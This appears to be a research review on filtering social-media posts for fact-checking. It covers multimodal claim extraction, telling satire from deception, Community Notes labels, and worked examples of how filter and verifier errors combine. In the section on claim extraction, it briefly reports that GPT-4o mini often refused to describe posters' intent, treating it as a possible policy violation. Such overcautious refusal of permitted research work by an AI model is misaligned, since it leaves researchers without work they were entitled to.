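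AI-generated material caused different errors in different models. The researchers had two models write new captions for real images and treated them all as not check-worthy. TinyBERT still flagged more than half of the captions written by one model, BLIP. The researchers also replaced real pictures with generated ones and kept the original labels. A small image-only model then flagged many more harmless posts, apparently because the pictures looked artificial. Pixtral made a smaller error in the opposite direction, flagging check-worthy claims about 10 per cent less often when the image generator Flux had made their pictures.

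Pixtral was the most accurate on the real pairs, but it needed at least a hundred times as much computation as the fine-tuned models and about ten thousand times as much as TinyBERT. If a small text model screened the posts first to save money, a claim that appears only in the picture might never reach the large model.

### Claims that nobody writes out

One post on X consisted of the question "Are you awake yet?" and a meme offering a "little science lesson" about melting icebergs. The meme implied that melting ice doesn't raise the sea level, although ice that melts on land does. *MMMMM* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) includes the post in a collection of 26,979 misleading posts with images. A filter that processes only text would receive just the question and probably drop the post.

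In other misleading posts, the image plays no part in the deception. "Decorative", the label for such images, was the second most common in the same collection. This helps explain why text models can score well on average and still miss posts like the iceberg meme.

After a system decides that such a post contains a claim, somebody also has to write the claim as a sentence for the verifier. *Multimodal Claim Extraction for Fact-Checking* (Teo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MMCE, a dataset of 732 posts with images that fact-checkers had investigated, each paired with the fact-checkers' wording of the claim. The paper also presents MICE, a system that tries to work out what a post means before it writes the claim.

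In one example, a post compares a man at a protest in Brazil with the "Q Shaman", Jake Angeli, who wore horns during the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The post calls the Brazilian "less cool than US 1/6 version". Gemini 2.0 Flash was given the post, its images and some worked examples, and it simply restated this opinion, which no evidence could confirm or refute.

MICE first runs the images through a program that describes them, lists objects and reads any printed words. For this post, the program detects a man with horns, a flag and a megaphone. A multimodal language model then describes the post's intention, tone and context, and what the images add to them. Here it gives the intention as comparing two protests, the tone as sarcastic and dismissive, and the context as Brazil's Independence Day protests of 7 September 2021 and the Capitol attack. It also describes the two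 men's costumes as similar.

In the last step, a model receives the post and all these notes, along with up to five similar posts and their correct claims. It leaves out the joke about who is cooler and writes a checkable claim, that the Brazilian protest of 7 September 2021 included a figure similar to the Q Shaman.

But the fact-checkers had written, "A Brazilian QAnon shaman was spotted at Brazil congress invasion". Rioters invaded Brazil's congress in January 2023, more than a year after the 2021 protest in MICE's claim. If the photograph came from that protest, MICE's claim would be true and the fact-checkers' claim false. A verifier that checked only MICE's claim could then clear a misleading post.

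The extra analysis can also miss a post's claim. Another post joked that South Korea's first lady "went to sleep soundly" at an event. The claim fact-checkers identified was that she had fallen asleep during her husband's speech. Gemini on its own wrote that she appeared to be sleeping, whereas MICE wrote that her posture and expression suggested boredom.

### Better matches, but perhaps less faithful ones

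Teo and colleagues scored each generated claim from 1 to 4 on how well it matched the fact-checkers' claim. They also measured faithfulness, meaning whether the claim must be true if the post is true. The comparison system in this table used the same model, post, images and worked examples but did not include MICE's analysis.

| Posts and rater | Model | Match, without → with MICE | Fully faithful, without → with MICE |
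|---|---|---|---|
| 50 intent-critical posts, human raters | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.60 → 3.31 | 76% → 81% |
| Same 50 posts, automatic rater | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.08 → 3.56 | 68% → 48% |
| All 732 posts, automatic rater | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.21 → 3.25 | 70.5% → 54.9% |
| All 732 posts, automatic rater | Qwen2.5 VL 32B | 3.24 → 3.15 | 71.8% → 52.7% |
| All 732 posts, automatic rater | GPT-4o mini | 3.22 → 3.13 | 69.9% → 65.8% |

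The improvement on the 50 posts is large, but the researchers chose those posts to represent the mistakes that MICE was designed to fix. On the full dataset, MICE improved one model slightly and made two slightly worse. Simply adding the images to the text helped more consistently, raising the match by about 0.3 points for all three models.

The human and automatic ratings differed on whether MICE made claims less faithful. The human raters were four of the researchers, who didn't know which system had produced each claim. Krippendorff's alpha between their faithfulness ratings and the automatic ones was 0.07, barely better than chance. Alpha among the human raters was only 0.14, so their ratings don't establish whether MICE reduced faithfulness either.

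Some of the disagreement may come from the task itself, because a claim that makes sense without the post often needs a name, place or date that the post left out. A strict rater may call adding that detail unfaithful, while another may accept it as obvious background. The Brazilian example shows that these details can be useful and still send the verifier to the wrong event.

*SAFE-MR* (2026), a rumour-detection system, handles added details more cautiously. It records whether each claim is stated in the text or inferred from the image, and it doesn't treat a date or location as shown in the image unless it is visible there. With a record like this, a reviewer could see that MICE had supplied the date of a protest and check it before relying on it.

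MICE also can't yet act as a filter. Its prompt includes a question about intention, with "entertain" and "satire" among the possible answers, but the last step requires a main claim even if the post has none. Every post in MMCE contained a claim that fact-checkers had thought worth investigating, so the scores don't measure how often MICE would extract an accusation from a harmless joke.

### What newer models have shown

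The models that Teo and colleagues compared date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much stronger. To check whether newer training data helped a model recognise the events, the researchers also tried the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 posts from late 2024. It scored 3.10 for the match, no real improvement over the 3.08 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the trial compared only these two small, fast models.

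In a larger test, *Seeing Through Deception*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked fourteen models, including some of the leading ones of early 2025, to recognise misleading news items. They used AI to create 12,000 items by altering either the caption or the image of a real one. Some changes were meant to mislead and others kept the original meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught about 93 per cent of the seriously misleading captions but only 66 to 74 per cent of the seriously misleading images, depending on the prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini caught 91 to 94 per cent of the captions and 42 to 67 per cent of the images.

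Some of the images may have been harder for people to judge, too. People who compared a sample of the altered items with the originals agreed with the intended label for 99 per cent of the caption changes and 89 per cent of the image changes. But the gap between captions and images was much wider for the models. Wu and colleagues found that models often relied on surface cues, such as a professional style or a good match between picture and text.

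Borenstein and colleagues used a newer model, Qwen3.5 27B, to label how images misled people. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its labels and judged 79 per cent correct. But for several steps, the model also received the Community Note that explained what was wrong with the post. A filter has to work before anyone has written such a note, so it would probably do worse.

Mistakes in writing out a claim can make later verdicts less accurate. Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025), in *M4FC*, had models extract claims from screenshots of posts. They examined 50 claims from the best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and found 38 accurate, nine partly correct and three wrong because the model had missed sarcasm. One of the three was the opposite of what the poster meant. In a separate test of verdicts on English claims, GPT-4o mini's F1 fell from 0.72 with the fact-checkers' claims to 0.62 with extracted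 ones.

Geng and colleagues also asked models to describe each poster's intent. The answers scored poorly, and GPT-4o mini often refused the task as a possible policy violation. Giving it the correct intent, taken from the fact-checkers' articles, raised the F1 of its verdicts by only about 0.01. Intent may still help a filter, because this test used only posts that fact-checkers had already selected. Borenstein and colleagues left intent out of their labels because, they argued, nobody can label it reliably from a post's content alone.

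## Telling satire and jokes from deception

A poster's intent matters most when a post might be satire, because satire and deception can make the same false statement in the same news style. *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* (Poulsen, Bond and Garrett, 2023) quotes a satirical headline from 2019, "Confronted With Details Of Green New Deal, Ocasio-Cortez Claims Not To Speak English". A partisan website could have run the same headline to damage the congresswoman. A verifier would find the statement false in both cases, and only the author's purpose would distinguish satire from deception.

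Songs and dances cause this problem less often, because they rarely look like reporting, whereas satirical news copies that look on purpose.

### Five clues and how they fail

Readers can recognise satire by its source, a label, absurd content, exaggeration or their knowledge of the real event. The source also gives researchers a convenient way to label articles. For *A Multi-Modal Method for Satire Detection using Textual and Visual Cues*, Li, Levi and colleagues (2020) collected headlines and thumbnail images from 4,000 articles on four self-declared satirical websites, including The Babylon Bee, and 6,000 articles on six news sites, including Reuters. They fine-tuned ViLBERT, a transformer that processes words and images together, and it classified 93.8 per cent of the test articles correctly. A model using only the headlines reached 91.3 per cent, and one using only the images reached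 73.5 per cent. Labelling every article as news would have been correct 60 per cent of the time.

The same ten websites supplied both the training and the test articles, so ViLBERT may have learned how each site writes its headlines. The dataset also contains only satire and real news, so the score doesn't measure how well the model separates satire from deception. Outside the dataset, other sites sometimes copy satirical articles and present them as real. Under its *Satire Policy*, the fact-checking website Lead Stories labels these copies "False", even though the original was a joke.

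Labels can also be misleading. Lead Stories treats a clear disclaimer as evidence of satire, but regards one in a tiny font or a page footer as a possible sign of deception. A program that only searches the page for the word "satire" would treat the two alike. A shared screenshot of the headline may leave out the disclaimer, and many jokes never had one.

Absurdity is an unreliable sign of satire. When Li, Levi and colleagues examined a fifth of ViLBERT's mistakes, they found that it had classified a bizarre but true story, "Cutout of Jeffrey Epstein appears in stands at UK soccer game", as satire. Satire can also be plausible. Nieman Lab (2019) gives the example of a story in The Onion in which John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, described an attack on two Saudi oil tankers as "an attack on all Americans".

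Li, Levi and colleagues hoped to identify the absurd stories by their doctored pictures. They saved each image again at a known level of compression and measured how much each pixel changed, since a pasted-in object may change differently from its surroundings. A network trained on these differences was right only 44.2 per cent of the time, worse than labelling every story as news. Most pictures on the web have already been compressed several times, which hides the traces of editing, and news organisations also edit their photographs.

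Exaggeration is common in serious headlines. ViLBERT classified Politico's "Tammy Duckworth bursts into VP contention" as satire, perhaps because it took "bursts" literally. To recognise exaggeration in a political story, a reader also has to know how politicians normally talk. This changes over time, so a statement that would have been an obvious joke ten years ago may now be an ordinary quotation.

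ViLBERT made the opposite mistake with "Bernie Sanders Welcomed As Newest Member Of Alt-Right After Joe Rogan Endorsement", from The Babylon Bee. The photograph was the podcast episode's real thumbnail, and readers get the joke only if they know that Sanders is on the left and the alt-right is on the far right. *Reverse-Engineering Satire* (2019) explains why the wording seldom helps identify satire. Many satirical headlines depend on a false analogy that the writer never signals with a word such as "like". In a headline about God receiving a psychiatric diagnosis, readers have to notice for themselves that unpredictability, a fault in a human patient, is a sign of perfection in a god.

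Some jokes are hard to understand without local knowledge. *Deceptive Humor* (2025), a multilingual dataset of humorous comments based on fabricated claims, includes the question "Are temples now just stepping stones for interfaith harmony campaigns?" The question is labeled "high satire", but a model rated it "low satire", probably because the criticism is indirect and depends on cultural context.

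Current models have far more political knowledge than ViLBERT had and would probably interpret the Sanders joke correctly. They can also search the web to check whether a bizarre story is true, but knowing that a story is false doesn't show whether its author was joking.

### Satire against fake news

Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, tested the more relevant comparison, between satire and fake news. They used 20,000 post titles from Fakeddit, a Reddit dataset, half from its satire category and half from its "misleading" and "manipulated" categories. Of the ten fairly small transformers they fine-tuned, MiniLM was the most accurate, at 87.6 per cent. RoBERTa-base came within a quarter of a percentage point but made different mistakes. The table shows the two models' error rates applied to 1,000 titles of each kind.

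| Model | Satire classified as fake news | Fake news classified as satire |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 131 | 118 |
| RoBERTa-base | 78 | 175 |

RoBERTa-base would suit someone who mainly wants to avoid flagging jokes as fake news, and MiniLM would suit someone who mainly wants to catch fake news. Moving either model's threshold would also change the balance between these two goals.

The scores may overstate both models' ability, because Fakeddit's labels come from the forum where each post appeared. A model can do well by recognising how people write titles in a particular forum. Even TinyBERT, with only two layers and about 4.4 million parameters, reached 82.4 per cent, which suggests much of the task doesn't require understanding a joke. However, Chhetri and colleagues found that many of the titles weaker models got wrong were also difficult for the larger ones, so some titles may be ambiguous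 without the rest of the post.

Another problem is that the researchers treat manipulated content as intentionally deceptive. People also edit photographs for fun, and the label doesn't show why a picture was edited.

### Humour, art or misinformation

AI image generators have made it easy to illustrate a joke or a lie with a realistic picture. *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI-generated picture of a stone in Antarctica. The post says that nobody is talking about the stone and adds, "I wonder why." Without those words, the picture could be fantasy art.

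The researchers built S-HArM, a dataset of 9,576 posts with images that were probably AI-generated, divided equally among humour or satire, art, and misinformation. They labelled Reddit posts by forum or by a tag on the post, and read 20 posts from each forum to check that it was suitable. For art on X, they used a community for AI-generated art.

The other X labels came from Community Notes, where contributors who write a note can tick boxes to describe the post. A post went into the humour class if the contributor had ticked either of two boxes for satire, and into the misinformation class if they had ticked a box for misleading content and neither satire box. In both cases the note also had to mention AI.

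There were too few such posts to train a model, so the researchers made a separate training set. They collected posts with real pictures, mostly from other forums, and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce an artificial version of each picture, keeping the original text. This gave them 87,522 examples, and they held back a fifth for validation.

The best model joined embeddings of the image and the text and passed them to a small classifier. It correctly classified 96.6 per cent of the validation examples but only 71.6 per cent of the real AI-generated posts. On the real posts, using text alone gave 65.4 per cent accuracy and using images alone gave at most 63.8 per cent, so combining them helped. The 25-point drop is unsurprising, because the validation and training examples came from the same sources and the same program made all their images, whereas the real posts came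 from many image generators and largely from different communities.

The average also hides a very weak result.

| Class | Posts from X | Correct | Posts from Reddit | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour or satire | 436 | 13.56% | 2,756 | 69.59% |
| Art | 1,596 | 72.71% | 1,596 | 61.36% |
| Misinformation | 3,192 | 85.59% | 0 | – |

The model recognised only about 59 of the 436 humorous posts from X. The published results don't show which label it gave the rest, but "misinformation" is the most likely, because that was the correct label for 89 per cent of the X posts in the training set. Skoularikis and colleagues blame the poor result on the shortage of humorous X posts in the data.

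All the misinformation came from X and most of the humour from Reddit, so a model could score well by identifying the site rather than the poster's purpose. Labelling every X post misinformation and every Reddit post humour would be right for 62.1 per cent of the real posts. The model wasn't given the platform, but it could have inferred it, because posts on X tend to be longer and people write differently there. It can't have relied on platform alone, because it recognised most of the art from X even though its training set contained none.

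The jokes from X may also have been harder to classify. Someone had written a note mentioning AI on each of them, whereas the Reddit jokes came mostly from forums devoted to AI memes. To measure how much the platform matters, researchers would need jokes and misinformation from the same site, ideally from similar accounts.

The paper reports a "balanced accuracy" of 75.49 per cent for X, which makes the result look better than it was. Balanced accuracy normally means the average of the class scores, which is 57.3 per cent for the three classes here. The published figure is close to the share of all X posts that the model got right, most of which were misinformation.

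### What "prefer misinformation" trades away

Skoularikis and colleagues also gave the task to Llama-3.2-11B, a small multimodal language model, without any training examples. It scored 50.1 per cent and often confused satire with misinformation. They then told it to choose "misinformation" whenever it was deciding between the two, and its score rose to 62.3 per cent. Asking it to describe the image before answering raised the score further, to 66.7 per cent.

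The added instruction makes the model give one answer more often, much as lowering a threshold does, but does not explain how to tell a joke from a lie. With it, the model labelled about 1,170 more posts correctly, which probably means it had been mistaking a lot of misinformation for satire. It will also have mislabelled some jokes it had previously got right, but the researchers do not report separate scores for humour and misinformation, so the number is unknown.

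Whether the instruction is worthwhile depends on how common jokes are. Suppose it corrects the model's answers on 50 per cent of misinformation posts but introduces errors on 10 per cent of jokes. On a test with 1,000 of each, the model gains 500 right answers and loses 100. In a feed with 1,000 misinformation posts and 10,000 jokes, it still gains 500 but loses 1,000.

An operator might still prefer those results if a missed lie does much more harm than an unnecessary check. However, an unnecessary check is more harmful for satire than for most other posts wrongly sent to the verifier. The verifier will often find no evidence about a song lyric, but it may well find that a satirical news story is false and report it as misinformation.

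### Explaining the joke

Explaining what a piece of satire criticises probably takes more understanding than only recognising its style. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, asked models to explain articles from The Onion and The Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site. They borrowed from literary theory the idea of an unreliable narrator, whose account the reader should not trust.

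In one satirical article, a woman looks up from her phone to announce that she will read 20 books this year. The narrator presents this as a serious decision, while the author expects her to go back to scrolling. The model is prompted to identify the type of narrator, such as one who fails to notice what is obviously wrong, then describe what the narrator says, what the author means and how the difference creates the joke.

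Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the answers from 1 to 5. Four small open models averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 for identifying the real person, event or behaviour that an article was mocking. They often repeated the article's invented characters and events as if they were real, the same mistake a literal-minded fact-checker would make. On 100 Australian articles, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 4.5, even though they mostly answered without searching the web.

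The narrator prompt improved the small models' explanations in 16 of 17 comparisons, but the literary theory behind it may have contributed little. A prompt with the same four steps and no mention of a narrator produced larger gains in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings of the explanations are also less reliable than those of the target. Three people who checked a sample agreed well about the target but poorly about the quality of the explanation.

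These results are encouraging about recent models' ability to explain satire, but every article in the study was satirical. A model that can explain a joke when asked might also invent one to explain a false claim that was meant seriously. To test a filter, researchers would have to mix in deceptive articles on the same subjects and see whether the model wrongly identified jokes in them.

Pictures without words have been harder, at least for older models. *SatireDecoder* (Jiang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used drawings that put an ordinary scene beside a contradictory one. People judged 61 per cent of the explanations from Qwen2.5-VL, a small model, to be correct. The figure rose to 71 per cent when other programs first listed the objects in each half, described the scenes and identified the differences. Most satirical posts don't split the contradiction into two halves, so a system would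 need an extra step to find it.

### Judging the author or the audience

A comedian may post a fake headline that regular followers recognise as a joke but thousands of strangers believe. On Searle's account, the comedian has pretended to assert something and hasn't lied. A filter for posts intended to inform should therefore exclude the post, however many people misunderstand it.

The fact-checking site Lead Stories rates an untrue story as satire if it is funny, mocks or criticises people or ideas, and "a reasonable person can tell it is a joke". Its staff normally don't check satire, but they may do so if several comments suggest that people believed the story. The rating matters because platforms often exempt satire from the penalties for false news.

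Fairness is one reason to judge the author rather than readers' reactions. Satirists often stay in character, and a joke labelled as a joke may stop being funny. If misunderstanding were enough to make a post misinformation, the least informed readers would decide what everyone else could joke about. A post's classification would also depend on where it had spread. Lead Stories mentions children, drunk people and foreign journalists who have never heard of The Onion, and it admits that the definition of "reasonable" is flexible.

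One argument for judging a post by how its audience takes it is that replies and comments are visible, while the author's purpose cannot be observed directly. A false belief can also do the same harm whether it began as a joke or a lie, and a writer who wants to deceive people can always say afterwards that it was a joke.

Part of the disagreement disappears once penalties and corrections are decided separately. The author's purpose matters for deciding whether they lied and deserve a penalty, but a post that readers misunderstand can need a correction even if its author did nothing wrong.

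### How often readers believe satire

Poulsen and colleagues measured belief in 120 false political claims that had spread widely on Facebook in 2019, including 48 from satirical stories. Every two weeks for six months, a panel of Americans rated new claims from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The analysis covers 480 Democrats and Republicans. On average, 7 per cent rated a satirical claim "definitely true", compared with 9 per cent for other false claims. For individual satirical claims, the share ranged from under 3 per cent to about 16 per cent.

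Some of these people probably answered insincerely. In a similar survey by the same researchers, an average of 4 per cent of respondents said that invented falsehoods which had never circulated were definitely true. If the same share answered insincerely in 2019, real belief averaged closer to 3 per cent for satire and 5 per cent for the other claims.

Li, Levi and colleagues cite a survey with much higher figures, in which up to 28 per cent of Republicans and 14 per cent of Democrats said that Babylon Bee stories were definitely true. The usual figures were lower, and belief depended heavily on whom the claim attacked. In Poulsen and colleagues' data, 20 per cent of Republicans and 7 per cent of Democrats believed a satirical claim that the Democratic congresswoman Ilhan Omar had called being Jewish a hostile act.

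Poulsen and colleagues showed people only a plain summary of each claim, without the original headline, picture or source, so these percentages don't measure how many readers misread satire when they see it. Someone who believed a claim might have misread the joke, heard the claim from a friend who had, or found it plausible. The results are still useful to a platform that wants to know which false beliefs are circulating, and they suggest that satire isn't automatically harmless.

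Claims from stories with more likes, shares and comments were more widely believed, and the link was stronger for satire. Popularity may make a joke more convincing, or believable jokes may spread further. Repetition probably contributes, since people tend to rate even ridiculous satirical headlines as truer if they saw them two days earlier.

Labels can help. On Facebook posts, a warning that the publisher describes itself as humorous has worked better than warnings from fact-checkers or other users, possibly because it explains why the statement is false. But a wrong label could do harm. People find accurate headlines less credible when they are labelled "AI-generated", and a humour label on a serious warning might similarly make readers dismiss it.

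### Two boxes for satire

Community Notes contributors can label a post as satire in two ways. If they consider the post misleading, they can tick a box that Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* describes as "a joke or satire that might be misinterpreted as a fact". If they consider it not misleading, they can tick "clearly satire". Either way, they judge the post to be a joke, but their choice of box also records whether they think readers are likely to notice. Skoularikis and colleagues lost that information by combining both boxes into one humour class.

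Contributors don't always use the boxes consistently, which makes the boxes less useful as training data. In one record in the Birdwatch Archive, which keeps copies of notes, the contributor ticked "clearly satire" and used the note to argue with other contributors about whether jokes should get notes. In another, the contributor ticked the box for satire that might mislead, but the note begins "This is true" and links to a ranking of Community Notes.

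Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, sorted four years of English Community Notes by topic and found 33,628 about satire and parody, the sixth-largest group. Typical words in these notes include "joke", "clearly" and "nnn", short for "no note needed". Only 8.3 per cent of notes on all subjects won enough support from people who usually disagree to appear publicly. The rest, including those with a satire box ticked, may reflect only one person's opinion.

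Public notes have a different weakness. Jude and Matamoros-Fernández (2025), in *Community Notes and its Narrow Understanding of Disinformation*, studied public notes on posts that contributors had classified as satirical and found that contributors mostly asked whether the post was literally true. One post used an edited screenshot to claim that Elon Musk had changed the colour of the like button, a running joke on the site. It received four notes, one of which became public.

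The researchers suspect that harmless jokes like this are especially likely to get public notes, because people of all political views can agree that the screenshot is fake. Notes on jokes that relied on racist or sexist stereotypes corrected the facts but didn't address the harm. The study was qualitative, so it can't show how common either pattern is. But if the researchers are right, training a filter on public notes would give it too many easy jokes and too few of the political ones people argue about.

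A filter could still apply the idea behind the boxes by giving each post two scores, one for whether the author is serious and one for whether readers are likely to believe it. It would send serious claims to verification and drop obvious jokes. Jokes that might fool people would go to a human reviewer, who could add a humour label without accusing the author of lying. The second score would need updating as replies arrive, because a new post has no replies to show how readers have understood it.

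Each copy would also need its own scores, because someone who reposts the headline about Ocasio-Cortez as news is making a serious claim, even though the person who wrote it was joking.

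## How the filter's errors change the final result

Precision and recall describe the filter alone. To find out how much misinformation a whole system catches, one has to combine the filter's errors with the verifier's:

false claims caught = number of false claims × share of them the filter passes × share of those the verifier catches

The filter's share sets a ceiling for the whole system, however good the verifier is.

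Researchers usually measure a filter's recall on claims in general, but the formula requires its recall on false claims, which can be higher or lower. Some misleading videos are easy to spot because they use alarming language. Shin, Chaudhary and colleagues found that 62 per cent of the food-fear videos in their collection used at least one hook such as "toxic", "poison" or "never eat". Other false claims are made through hints, questions or jokes, which filters tend to miss.

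### An invented feed of 100,000 videos

In an example with invented numbers, 10,000 of 100,000 videos make a claim, and 1,000 of those claims are false. The filter passes 85 per cent of the claims and 10 per cent of the entertainment, which here means every video without a claim. The verifier flags 90 per cent of false claims, 5 per cent of true ones and 20 per cent of entertainment.

| | Videos | Passed by the filter | Flagged, with filter | Flagged, without filter |
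|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 1,000 | 850 | 765 | 900 |
| True claims | 9,000 | 7,650 | about 380 | 450 |
| Entertainment | 90,000 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 17,500 | about 2,950 | 19,350 |

The filter reduces the system's wrong flags from 18,450 to about 2,180, but it also reduces the number of false claims caught from 900 to 765. Only about a quarter of the remaining flags are right, because entertainment posts are so common that even a small share of them outnumbers the false claims.

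Now suppose the filter passes only half of the false claims but 8,000 of the 9,000 true ones. It passes 8,500 of the 10,000 claims, so its recall on claims in general is still 85 per cent. But the system now catches only 450 false claims, a drop that the usual test score doesn't show.

The verifier's rates apply to videos that passed the filter, so rates measured on other videos may not hold. A verifier tested on an ordinary mix of songs and sketches might flag 20 per cent of them. Entertainment that passes the filter probably looks more like news than most entertainment does, so the verifier may flag more of it. If it flagged 40 per cent, wrong flags would rise from about 2,180 to 3,980. The false claims that pass may be the plainly worded ones, which are probably easier to verify. If so, lowering the filter's threshold would add harder claims, and the verifier might catch fewer than 90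 per cent of those.

### How common claims are

The filter's value depends heavily on how many videos make claims. This table is based on the same error rates and the assumption that one claim in ten is false.

| Share of videos that make claims | False claims caught, with / without filter | Wrong flags, with / without filter | Wrong flags avoided per false claim lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77 / 90 | 2,020 / 19,850 | 1,320 |
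| 10% | 765 / 900 | 2,180 / 18,450 | 120 |
| 30% | 2,295 / 2,700 | 2,550 / 15,350 | 32 |
| 50% | 3,825 / 4,500 | 2,910 / 12,250 | 14 |

A filter with these error rates is easy to justify on a feed that is almost all entertainment, but much harder to justify on one where half the videos make claims, particularly if the operator thinks a missed health scare does more harm than a dozen wrong flags.

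Good measurements of the share of posts in real feeds that make claims are hard to find. Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) came closest to a complete sample of TikTok in *Just Another Hour on TikTok*. They worked out how TikTok constructs its post IDs, generated possible IDs and requested the posts. This gave them nearly everything still available from one hour in April 2024 and from one minute of every hour in a day. They estimated that users had created 269 million posts that day. When they grouped the videos by topic, the largest group showed a person talking to the camera, a format that suits both health claims and anecdotes. The political groups they mention were tiny. Commentary on police operations in Pakistan, for example, made up 0.025 per cent of videos. But they didn't count how many videos made claims.

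The share among uploads also differs from the share among videos people watch. In the same data, the most common view count was around 100, while the average was about 2,500, so a minority of videos received much of the viewing. Operators concerned about harm should apply the formula to views as well as videos, since dropping one false claim with a million views may matter more than dropping a thousand that hardly anyone saw.

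Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) weighted posts by views. Professional fact-checkers labelled random samples from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, and found false or misleading claims in about 25 per cent of the TikTok sample. This figure does not describe the whole feed, because the researchers had searched for keywords on five topics, including health and migration, and then used GPT-4o mini to remove gossip, entertainment and sport. Half of the keywords were ambiguous or typical of misinformation.

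The figure is more useful as a rough guide to how many claims on contentious subjects are false. If a quarter of the 10,000 claims in the invented feed were false, instead of a tenth, the system with a filter would catch about 1,910 of them and make about 2,120 wrong flags, so nearly half its flags would be right. The count also depends on what qualifies as false. The TikTok figure rose to about 43 per cent when Science Feedback included abusive posts and posts that support a misleading narrative without stating anything false. A filter that looks for explicit claims would probably drop many of the posts that only support a misleading narrative.

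### What to do with posts below the threshold

A hard cut-off treats a post just below the threshold the same as one with the lowest score. It also passes every post that scores above the threshold, which on election night may be far more than the verifier or the fact-checkers can handle.

Ranking avoids this by ordering the posts so that fact-checkers can work down the list as far as they have time for. Full Fact's software works this way. According to a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network, its engineers fine-tuned the language model BERT in 2019 to sort claims by type, using tens of thousands of human annotations. If the fact-checkers can handle 17,500 posts, ranking gives the same result as a threshold that passes 17,500. Ranking helps on other days, because they can stop earlier or go further, and a post near the bottom can move up if it suddenly becomes popular. But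 a false claim that the model labels as a dance with high confidence stays near the bottom however the list is used.

Sending uncertain posts to human reviewers works only if the filter's mistakes have scores near the threshold. Suppose that 100 of the 150 false claims the filter dropped are among the 2,000 posts just below the threshold, and that reviewers pass all 100. The share of false claims passed then rises from 85 to 95 per cent, and the system catches 855 instead of 765. At half a minute per post, the review takes about 17 hours. In practice reviewers would miss some of the 100, because trained annotators often disagree about what a claim is. The other 50 false claims scored well below the threshold, so reviewers never see them.

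A random sample of the dropped posts is the only one of these methods that can reveal mistakes the filter made with high confidence, but the sample needs to be large. In the invented feed, the filter drops 82,500 videos, and 150 of them contain false claims. A sample of 1,000 would include about two of these. If the filter were dropping half of all false claims, the same sample would include about six, but chance could easily hide a difference between such small numbers. With a sample of 5,000, the expected numbers are 9 and 30, which are easy to tell apart. Reviewers would need to fact-check only about 90 of those 5,000 videos, because the rest would contain no claims.

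Finding no false claims in a small sample of dropped posts is only weak evidence that the filter dropped none. If 1,000 randomly chosen dropped posts contain no false claims, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, 82,500 dropped videos would include nearly 250 false claims.

Science Feedback's sampling method would make fact-checking more efficient because it favours widely viewed posts. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter its sample as one with 10,000. But the sample came only from posts that GPT-4o mini had kept, so the 25 per cent figure excludes any misinformation the model removed as entertainment. Measuring how much it removed would require fact-checking a sample of the removed posts.

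### RealTiCheck and seven fact-checkers

The filter may still pass more claims than people can check, so some systems sort them again. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) tested this in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* with RealTiCheck, which searches the web for news about a claim and uses language models to judge whether the evidence supports it. Over six days, seven professional fact-checkers assessed 174 claims less than 24 hours old, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the system's.

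RealTiCheck labels a claim as supported if a large enough share of the evidence supports it. With the threshold at 75 per cent, the fact-checkers agreed with 88 per cent of the claims it labelled as supported (a precision of 0.88). A threshold of 25 per cent gave a better balance of precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.83. F1 was 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, which suggests that some of the system's apparent mistakes were on claims the fact-checkers themselves disagreed about.

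The stricter setting suits a newsroom that wants to set aside well-supported claims and spend its time on the rest. The news agency pressetext's *KI-Tool "RealTiCheck" überprüft Behauptungen* (2026) describes this as the tool's benefit, since the harder claims need more judgement and experience. But about one in eight of the claims set aside would be ones the fact-checkers hadn't found to be supported. Setting claims aside is another filter, and its losses compound those of the first.

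RealTiCheck's other verdict is "not supported", which can mean that the evidence contradicts a claim or that nobody has reported on it yet. True local news from an hour ago could get this verdict, and so could a song lyric. An operator who treated every unsupported statement as misinformation would therefore depend heavily on the filter to remove entertainment posts first. The study can't show how well that would work, because all 174 items were already claims.

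The choice of evidence also affects the final result. On existing benchmarks, Arya and colleagues improved macro F1 by 5.9 per cent when they used only mainstream news, by 14.7 per cent when they used only relevant documents, and by 19.1 per cent when they applied both restrictions.

### Judging purpose and truth together

Some newer systems have no separate filter and judge the whole video at once. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a video to two language-model checkers. One examines the content for signs of editing, contradictions between words and pictures, and what the researchers call "propagation intent". The other searches the web for evidence. A small trained network combines their answers and labels the video real or fake.

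"Propagation intent" here means inflammatory or manipulative expressions that could mislead people. This is a narrower test than whether the poster is serious. An angry comic monologue might contain many such expressions, while a calm, sincere falsehood might contain none. The system also has no label for videos that assert nothing, so it must classify a dance video as real or fake.

Its accuracy was 86.6 per cent on FakeTT, a set of TikTok videos, and 85.6 per cent on FakeSV, a Chinese set. According to the published counts, it caught 81 of 99 fake videos on FakeTT and wrongly flagged 22 of 200 real ones. On FakeSV, it caught 280 of 304 fake videos and wrongly flagged 54 of 238 real ones. The next table applies these rates to the invented feed, where only 1 video in 100 contains a false claim.

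| System | False claims caught | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, then the invented verifier | 765 | 2,180 |
| One-step system on every video, FakeTT rates | 818 | 10,890 |
| One-step system on every video, FakeSV rates | 921 | 22,460 |
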